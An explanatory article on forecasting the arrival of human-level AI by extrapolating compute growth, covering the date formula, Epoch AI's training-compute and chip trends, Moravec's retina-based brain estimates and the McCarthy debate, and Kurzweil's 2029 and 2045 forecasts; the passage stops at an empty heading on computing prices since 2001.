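# Extrapolating exponential compute trends to dates for human-level AI

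## How a growth rate is turned into a date

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when computers will reach human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. A forecaster estimates how much computation such a system would need, measures how fast the available computation is growing, and extends that growth to the date when enough will be available. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such forecasts in the 1970s. Later forecasters, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, changed the trend or the target but kept the basic arithmetic.

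People in the field call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total work done, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Most of the current figures below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI chips and models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the speed of the H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, as 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations every second. A training run, the process that produces an AI model from data, is measured in total FLOP. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. At its listed speed, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to do that much calculation, and 100,000 of them would take about a month. Real runs take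 longer because chips rarely sustain their listed speed.

### The formula

The forecaster picks a quantity, such as the compute of the largest training run, and fits its growth over past years. The forecaster then solves for the year in which it reaches the compute requirement, which is the amount of compute they assume is enough for human-level AI.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If the factor is g, then after t years the present value has become present × gᵗ. Setting this equal to the target and taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait T in years:

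T = ln(target / present) / ln(annual growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer. The graphs in this literature use a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten (one order of magnitude). Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale because the logarithm of present × gᵗ is log(present) + t × log(g), which rises by the same amount every year. The forecaster extends the line until it reaches the requirement and reads off the date.

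This example uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the present value and 10³⁰ FLOP as the target. The target is a round number chosen for illustration, not an estimate of what human-level AI needs. The ratio is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.60. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the wait is 7.60 / 1.61, or about 4.7 years. Equivalently, the target is 3.3 orders of magnitude above the present value, and compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude each year.

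The same gap takes 8.3 years to close at 2.5x a year, Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of AI chips sold, and 22 years at a doubling every two years. Counting from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the three growth rates give dates of early 2030, late 2033 and mid-2047.

The starting date affects the forecast. If training compute had kept growing at 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 would have been about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's published maximum is far lower, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A forecaster who took the 2025 figure and started extrapolating from November 2026 would make the predicted date 16 months later without good reason.

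### Fitting the growth rate

To find the growth rate g, a forecaster plots the logarithm of each past value against its date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives g. Choosing which points to include takes more judgment, and Epoch AI showed in a 2024 analysis how much that choice can matter.

Training compute for notable AI models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released, it grew 5.3x a year. But growth in the top-ten group slowed around 2018, and a line fitted only to the later data gives 4.2x. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x.

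Language models gave the fastest trend, 9.5x a year from June 2017. According to Epoch AI, this was because they began small and were catching up with the largest AI models of other kinds. Once they had caught up, around mid-2020, growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5x a year, the trend used in the worked example. The wait in that example would have been 3.4 years at 9.5x and 6.4 years at 3.3x. All these rates come from one research group and largely from one database.

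### Four quantities that grow at different speeds

Forecasts of human-level AI have used several different trends under the general heading of "computing power". Four of them need to be kept apart.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of a chip. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year. Two years is the customary figure, not a measurement of the newest chips.

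Price-performance is computing speed bought per dollar. It can rise without denser transistors, for example through better chip design, and it can stall when sellers raise their prices. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the total listed performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then price-performance roughly doubled every year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster would expect a 2,000-fold gain to take 130 years if they extended the slower rate, or 11 years if they extended the faster one.

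Total chip capacity is the combined speed of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI usually expresses as an equivalent number of H100s. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at roughly 6x in 2023, when orders surged after ChatGPT. These rates are for new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock, which is what a developer can use, roughly tripled in 2025. An earlier Epoch AI fit that reached back to 2022 gave 3.3x a year for total capacity. Stock and sales would grow at the same rate only after a long period of steady growth.

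Training compute is the total FLOP used in a training run. Epoch AI estimates its growth at 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (Moore's law) | 1.41x | 2 years | 0.15 | 22 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 19 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 | 8.3 |
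| Training compute | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.7 |

Training compute grows much faster than chips improve because developers also use more chips and run them for longer. Each year since 2018, according to Epoch AI, chips became about 1.4x faster, developers used about 1.7x more of them, and training runs lasted about 1.5x longer. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the first two factors gives the growth in speed of the machine doing the training, about 2.4x a year. Using a different method, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5x a year.

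The same gap appears in training costs, which Epoch AI estimates are growing 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49x annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2x, about the measured growth of training compute, although the figures cover different periods.

Each trend depends on an assumption about how AI developers will behave. Extending price-performance projects how much compute a fixed budget will buy. Extending total chip capacity assumes that the largest training run keeps using the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time. Extending the 5x trend assumes that budgets, chip counts or run lengths keep rising as they have. The section on projections of training runs to 2027 and 2030 discusses how long that can continue.

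### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. This fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress, and many forecasts count it by means of effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic gain since a base year

If developers in some later year need only a tenth of the compute that the base year's methods required, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. The growth factors for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that physical compute grows 5x a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed each year. Effective compute then grows 10x a year, and the 2,000-fold gap in the example closes in 3.3 years instead of 4.7.

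A forecaster can get the same result by counting only physical compute as supply and lowering the requirement each year as methods improve. Including better methods in supply as well would count the same progress twice. The forecaster also has to state the requirement's base year, because 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods is a much easier target than 10³⁰ FLOP with 2026 methods.

The algorithmic factor is harder to measure than the physical one. Epoch AI credited larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024, which leaves about a third for everything else. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that algorithmic gains may outweigh hardware growth and are hard to forecast, especially when companies keep their techniques private. Language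 models drafted the review and researchers checked it.

### How far an error moves the date

If compute grows by a factor of g each year and the true requirement is k times the assumed one, the wait becomes ln(k × target / present) / ln(g), which is the old wait plus ln(k) / ln(g). For a requirement ten times higher than assumed and growth of 5x a year, this adds 2.30 / 1.61, or about 1.4 years, however far away the original target was. If present compute is k times the assumed value instead, the wait shortens by ln(k) / ln(g).

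A tenfold error moves the date by a surprisingly small amount, but only if growth is fast. The date moves by 2.5 years if compute grows 2.5x a year, and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. Sarma and colleagues observe that modest changes in assumptions about biological efficiency can shift forecasts like Cotra's by decades. With a two-year doubling, an error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by 20 years. At 5x a year, it would take an error of fourteen orders of magnitude to move it that far.

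An error in the growth rate, by contrast, scales the whole wait, because ln(g) divides the whole expression. Halving ln(g) means taking the square root of the annual growth factor, which reduces it from 5x to about 2.2x and doubles the wait in the example from 4.7 years to 9.4. (Halving the factor itself, to 2.5x, is a slightly smaller change and gives the 8.3 years above.) For an error in the requirement to have the same effect, a forecaster would have to set the requirement too low by a factor of 2,000.

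The statistical uncertainty in the trend is much smaller than that. Across Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x growth a year, the wait ranges from 4.2 to 5.5 years. But the interval covers only how well the line fits past training runs, not the chance that growth changes afterwards. A slowdown lengthens only the part of the wait that remains when it begins. If training compute grew 5x a year for two years and 2.5x a year from then on, the wait in the example would be 6.8 years.

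### Three assumptions to test

The arithmetic is sound whatever numbers a forecaster uses, but its result is a date for human-level AI only if three assumptions hold: the trend continues, the estimate of the compute required is correct, and having that much compute leads to human-level AI.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting from GPT-3 to Google's Gemini Ultra. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 after a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the date formula, training compute reaches Gemini Ultra's level in August 2023 if it grows 5x a year and in February 2024 if it grows 4x. Google released the model in December 2023, between those two dates. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI had fitted the rates to data that included the later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found rates from 3.2x to 6.9x a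 year, a range that is compatible with what happened but far less precise.

Extrapolation can fail because the growth rate changes, as it did around 2010. Before then, according to figures that Human Progress republished, training compute for notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months; since then it has doubled roughly every six. Gemini Ultra used 100 million times the compute of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that marked a breakthrough in 2012. That increase took 11 years, but at the old pace it would have taken more than 46. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the earlier trend would have predicted far too little growth, even with a perfectly fitted line.

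The compute required for human-level AI can't be checked against a comparable record, because nobody has yet built a system that all sides accept as human-level and measured the compute it used. Forecasters have often used the human brain as a reference, but Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of its computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how. "Human-level" could also mean doing most economically valuable work or matching the best specialist in every field, and there is no reason for both to need the same compute.

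Even if an estimate of the brain's computing capacity is correct, a machine with that much compute might not be intelligent. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters assume the link between compute and intelligence but have not demonstrated it. The best evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers add compute and data. These laws hold over several orders of magnitude, but how prediction error relates to general intelligence remains unclear. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models of the current type lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that making them larger will not supply either. If he is right, the compute could arrive on schedule and human-level AI could still require a different design.

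## Moravec's forecasts from the retina and the price of computing

The dispute over whether AI lacks computing power or ideas goes back at least fifty years. In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a research student under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions from pairs of images. His laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe could not do this in real time. Moravec concluded that matching a whole nervous system would take enormously more speed and memory. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed better theory.

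Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts changed over thirty years. His estimate of the required computing power rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, while the forecast date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. An operation here is an ordinary computer instruction, and he usually gave speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The PDP-10 ran at about 1 MIPS. By human-level AI he meant a robot that could see, move and reason as well as a person, whereas many later definitions cover only intellectual work.

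### The estimate from neurons and transistors

Moravec got his original figure by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) assumes that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. The brain could therefore make 4 × 10¹³ binary changes a second, compared with about 10⁷ for a PDP-10 running the most efficient code possible. Moravec called the gap a factor of a million, although the division gives four million. A million PDP-10s would run 10¹² instructions a second.

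Moravec reached a similar factor by considering vision. He supposed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each million-pixel image and handles ten images a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this factor to 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

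Moravec based the date on the price of transistors, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. In 1974, when Intel was making a computer on a single chip, he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By 1976 he thought a much smaller budget would be enough. About $1,000 then bought the parts for a computer slightly weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall 100-fold in five years as microprocessors reached mass markets, and tenfold in the five years after that, which would reduce the total to $1 million by 1986.

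Prices fell far more slowly than Moravec had forecast. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) put a typical mid-1980s research workstation at about $10,000 for 1 MIPS. A million dollars would have bought a hundred of these, with one ten-thousandth of the computing power he had forecast. The comparison is a little unfair because a workstation included a screen and storage, which his $1,000 of parts did not, but those extras cannot account for a factor of 10,000.

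### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped counting switching operations and began comparing the retina with computer vision programs. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. Besides sensing light, it detects edges and motion, as robot vision programs also did. Moravec used the number of instructions those programs needed to estimate roughly how much computing matches a given amount of nerve tissue.

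The 1998 version of the calculation starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about edges or motion in one patch of the image, so one image yields a million detections. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the retina handles about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

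The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's mid-1980s estimate used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons. Its result of 10¹³ implies that he assumed the brain had about 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so the ratio of volumes is about ten times the ratio of neuron counts. Scaling by volume, which assumes that a large neuron does more computing than a small one, therefore raised the total tenfold.

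Moravec defended the change on evolutionary grounds. One large neuron takes as much material and energy as two half its size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He admitted that the retina might be untypical. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue, which would make 10¹⁴ too high. But the figure would be too low if the retina's need to be transparent ruled out better designs. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

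In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. By his figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small by one or two orders of magnitude, but his ratios imply that it was too large, since multiplying them by 1,000 MIPS gives only 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second. He also estimated the brain's computing power from the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex. He assumed 10¹⁴ connections, 100 signals a second along each and one instruction per signal, which gives 10¹⁶ instructions per second, close to Ray Kurzweil's later figure. Moravec answered that the number of switching events is a poor measure because only their results matter, a criticism that also applied to his own method in the 1970s.

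Moravec checked his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close chess match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/300 or 1/3 might have seemed just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher or lower.

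### Who would pay for the machine

Moravec's dates depended on who he thought would buy the computer. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo project for AI, but he thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to ask when an ordinary research budget would be enough. In 1998 he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he thought meant a "brain" costing about $1,000.

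The table includes two forecasts from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), where he first presented the retina argument at length. The $10,000 forecast is from his 2004 account.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | 10¹² | Linked processors, for $1 million | About 1986 |
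| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with a weapons-laboratory effort | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars | About 2008 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, estimated that machine calculation improves a thousandfold every twenty years over the long run. At that rate, each tenfold cut in the budget delays the forecast date by 6.7 years, and going from a $10 million machine to a $1,000 one delays it by 27. Switching from neuron count to volume multiplied the computing requirement by ten, which delays the date by only 6.7 years.

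That change should have pushed the date for a $1,000 machine from 2030 to about 2037. Moravec kept it before 2030 because he now had evidence of faster growth. By his figures, computing power at a given price had doubled every two years until the 1980s, every 18 months during that decade and every year in the late 1990s. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS required a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings. They would reach it in 2017 with yearly doubling, 2027 with doubling every 18 months and 2037 with doubling every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing from yearly doubling, but not for a return to doubling every two years.

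### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The supercomputer forecasts from the late 1970s onwards did well. The fastest machine at the end of 1997 ran 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, the speed that Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used as its starting point. Several supercomputers exceeded 10¹³ by the early 2000s, according to Moravec, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had done so with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. That met the *Mind Children* forecast of a $10 million machine that fast years early. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005. Supercomputer speeds are usually measured in FLOP per second on a standard mathematical benchmark, so they are only roughly comparable to Moravec's instructions per second.

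The price of 10¹⁴ operations per second depends heavily on the kind of operation. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. In 2026 that speed costs roughly $2,000 at list price, plus the rest of the computer, though shops have often charged more for the card. Nvidia rates the same card at over 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the much less precise 4-bit arithmetic that some AI models use, which lowers the price of 10¹⁴ operations per second to about $60.

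Moravec, however, was counting instructions on a general-purpose computer, whereas a graphics card gets its speed by applying the same operation to many numbers at once. A 16-core desktop processor running at 5 billion cycles a second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, completes 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, about 1/300 of the number needed. But edge and motion detection suit a graphics card well, so its speed at 32-bit arithmetic is probably the fairest comparison, and by that measure the 1998 forecast is close to schedule.

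### The claim that he predicted human-level AI for 2010

Later writers often give Moravec a date he does not seem to have chosen. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued against more recent forecasts based on the brain, partly through an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec forecasts "strong AI" for about 2010. Scott Alexander, summarising the dialogue, wrote that Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky also wrote that supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations a second in 2008, several years later than Moravec said they did.

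The likely source is the forecast in *Mind Children* of a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, which was about hardware and depended on the rate of improvement continuing. The publisher's description of the book puts "human equivalence" in machines within forty years, or by 2028. Readers still disagree over whether Moravec meant intelligent machines by that date or only the computing power for them, but neither reading gives a date of 2010.

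His papers from the 1990s distinguish more clearly between when hardware would be sufficient and when machines would be intelligent. In 1991 he expected hardware to match the human brain in less than fifty years, then asked where the software would come from, and he placed robots that could reason in 2030–2040. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. For intelligence itself, he compared growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It had already covered arithmetic in the lowlands and was reaching chess and theorem proving in the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048.

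The label fits Moravec's 1970s forecasts somewhat better, since he then expected the algorithms to evolve on the growing computer. But that plan depended on a huge project that nobody funded.

### McCarthy's objection and Moravec's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted that hardware was the obstacle. He thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also thought that existing ideas might be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy conceded, however, that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

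McCarthy also used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue against him. If vision takes a thousand simple operations per image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the machine should be able to fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model would need nine hours. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, so McCarthy said Moravec should be able to demonstrate one for vision on the machines he had. This is a strong argument against the claim that the methods already existed, but a weaker one against the view that researchers need fast computers to find them, because a program that takes nearly two days per picture allows very few experiments.

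Moravec replied that AI had made slow progress because its computers had hardly improved. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade, so they spent less on each machine as prices fell and gained no power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complained that the field had "swept under the rug" the idea that its computers were vastly inadequate, partly for fear of losing funding.

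After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to show abilities that researchers had failed to produce for decades. In Moravec's account, 1 MIPS is enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. As computers became faster, programs that learned from examples also began to replace hand-written rules. He expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, to do this training before manufacturers copied the results into each robot. His figure of 10¹⁴ was therefore an estimate for running a human-level system, not for training one.

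The economist Robin Hanson, in the commentary on the 1998 paper, questioned whether its examples supported such a general conclusion. The examples came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Faster progress in chess or vision does not show that hardware also limits progress on those problems. Moravec thought that his opponents had mistaken conscious reasoning for the whole of intelligence. In his view, most intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing".

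Hanson also asked whether funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each and the cost of computing halves every year. They would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If ten researchers shared the same budget, each would have a $10 million machine and enough power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. His doubt brings him closer to McCarthy than his slogans suggest, because it implies that hardware sets only the earliest possible date and the research still has to be done.

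We can use Moravec's robot forecasts to test how closely ability follows hardware. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected that between 2000 and 2010 there would be general-purpose robots that used about 1,000 MIPS and could climb stairs and find and handle most everyday objects. High-end personal computers reached that speed around 2000, but no robot with those abilities was on general sale by 2010. In 2004 the company Seegrid was putting about that much computing power into vehicles that could navigate on their own, a much narrower skill.

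## Kurzweil's forecasts from transistor density and computing price

Moravec revised his growth rate in response to new prices, but Ray Kurzweil thought he had found a law behind the growth. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper even after chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) and the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used this law to estimate when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain and, later, of all human brains together.

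### Moore's law as the fifth technology in a series

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil predicted that this growth would end by 2019, because transistors would then be only a few atoms wide. He expected computing power per dollar to keep growing, as it had since long before the first chip.

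Kurzweil's evidence was a graph of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, plotting the instructions per second each delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. He argued that engineers switch to a new technology as the old one levels off, so the S-curves together form continuous exponential growth. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

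Kurzweil also claimed that the growth rate itself rises, because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next and because better computers attract more spending. In his data, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966 and every year by the time of the essay. On a logarithmic scale, this is a line that bends upwards. He fitted a formula to it, in which cps stands for calculations per second:

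log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

For 2000 the formula gives 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 × 10⁹ cps for $1,000. Its slope implies a doubling time of 14 months in that year, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

### The price of one brain and of all brains

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting the connections between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

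Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for one human brain is 200 times Moravec's figure. For ten billion people, the total is 2 × 10²⁶ cps. According to Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. For one cent, the dates are 2037 and 2059.

The standard formula for steady growth gives the same first date. Starting from 2.5 × 10⁹ cps in 2000 and doubling every year, the wait is:

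T = ln(2 × 10¹⁶ / 2.5 × 10⁹) / ln 2 = 15.89 / 0.693 = 22.9 years

The rising growth rate makes almost no difference here because the formula's doubling time stays close to a year until 2023. It matters more for the later dates. If the doubling time stayed at one year, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains in 2056 instead of 2049.

The dates also depend on what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumed that the calculations would be the simple ones used in a neural network, which he thought special hardware could do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He estimated that this saving brought the dates forward by about six years, so without it the first date would be about 2029.

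### Human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045

Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 and 2045, and they refer to different events. By 2029 he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He first gave that date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he recalled that his first book, from the 1980s, had said only that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050.

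In a set of questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil rounded the brain's computing capacity to 10¹⁶ cps, expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by 2020, and gave scientists until the mid-2020s to model every region of the brain. He concluded from these estimates, rather than from a formula, that both the hardware and the software for human-level AI would exist by the end of the 2020s. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against him in 2002. The rules of the bet give each of three judges two hours with every candidate, which makes the test much harder than a short chat.

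Kurzweil defined the singularity as a time when technical progress becomes too fast for people to follow unless they enhance their own intelligence. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines would provide 10²⁶ cps, about as much as all living human brains. He did not think that would transform human life profoundly enough to be the singularity, so he set the date in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps and each year's new machines to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

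AI Impacts found it unclear why the transformation should wait for a billionfold surplus. If a millionfold surplus were enough, the transformation would come ten years sooner with yearly doubling. The date also depends heavily on the rising growth rate. Going from 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires a doubling every nine months on average. With yearly doubling, it would take until 2053.

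In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but described the singularity as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and expand their minds millions of times over by 2045. Lee Bo-hee (2026) reported in the newspaper *Seoul Shinmun* that Kurzweil said at a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, although its definition might be vague. In September, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he still stood by his forecasts.

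Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, arrived at a similar date partly through Kurzweil's work. He read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 and became convinced that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that as both grew, learning algorithms that could exploit them would become more valuable, so researchers would develop them. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, and in 2023 he still put the chance by 2028 at 50%. Although Legg's argument did not require anyone to map the brain first, his agreement with Kurzweil is weak evidence for either date because both relied on the same trend.

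### Transistor density since 2001

The number of transistors on a chip has kept close to Moore's law for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and the main chip of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card had 92 billion in 2025, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. Chips also grew from about 12 square millimetres to 750, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.8 years.

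Density now grows much more slowly than that. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, began volume production with its newest process at the end of 2025 and claims about 15% more density than a version of the previous process that entered production two years earlier. The RTX 5090 is no denser than its 2022 predecessor, the RTX 4090, because both are made with the same family of TSMC processes. Each has roughly 125 million transistors per square millimetre, and the newer chip has more in total only because it is larger.

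For his yearly doubling, Kurzweil assumed that every two years engineers would fit twice as many transistors on a chip and the circuits would also run twice as fast, for a fourfold gain. Speeds stopped doubling on this schedule soon after *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, because faster chips produced too much heat. The fastest desktop processors ran at just under 4 billion cycles a second in 2005 and run at about 6 billion today. Designers have since relied on making chips do more calculations at once.

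### The price of computing since 2001

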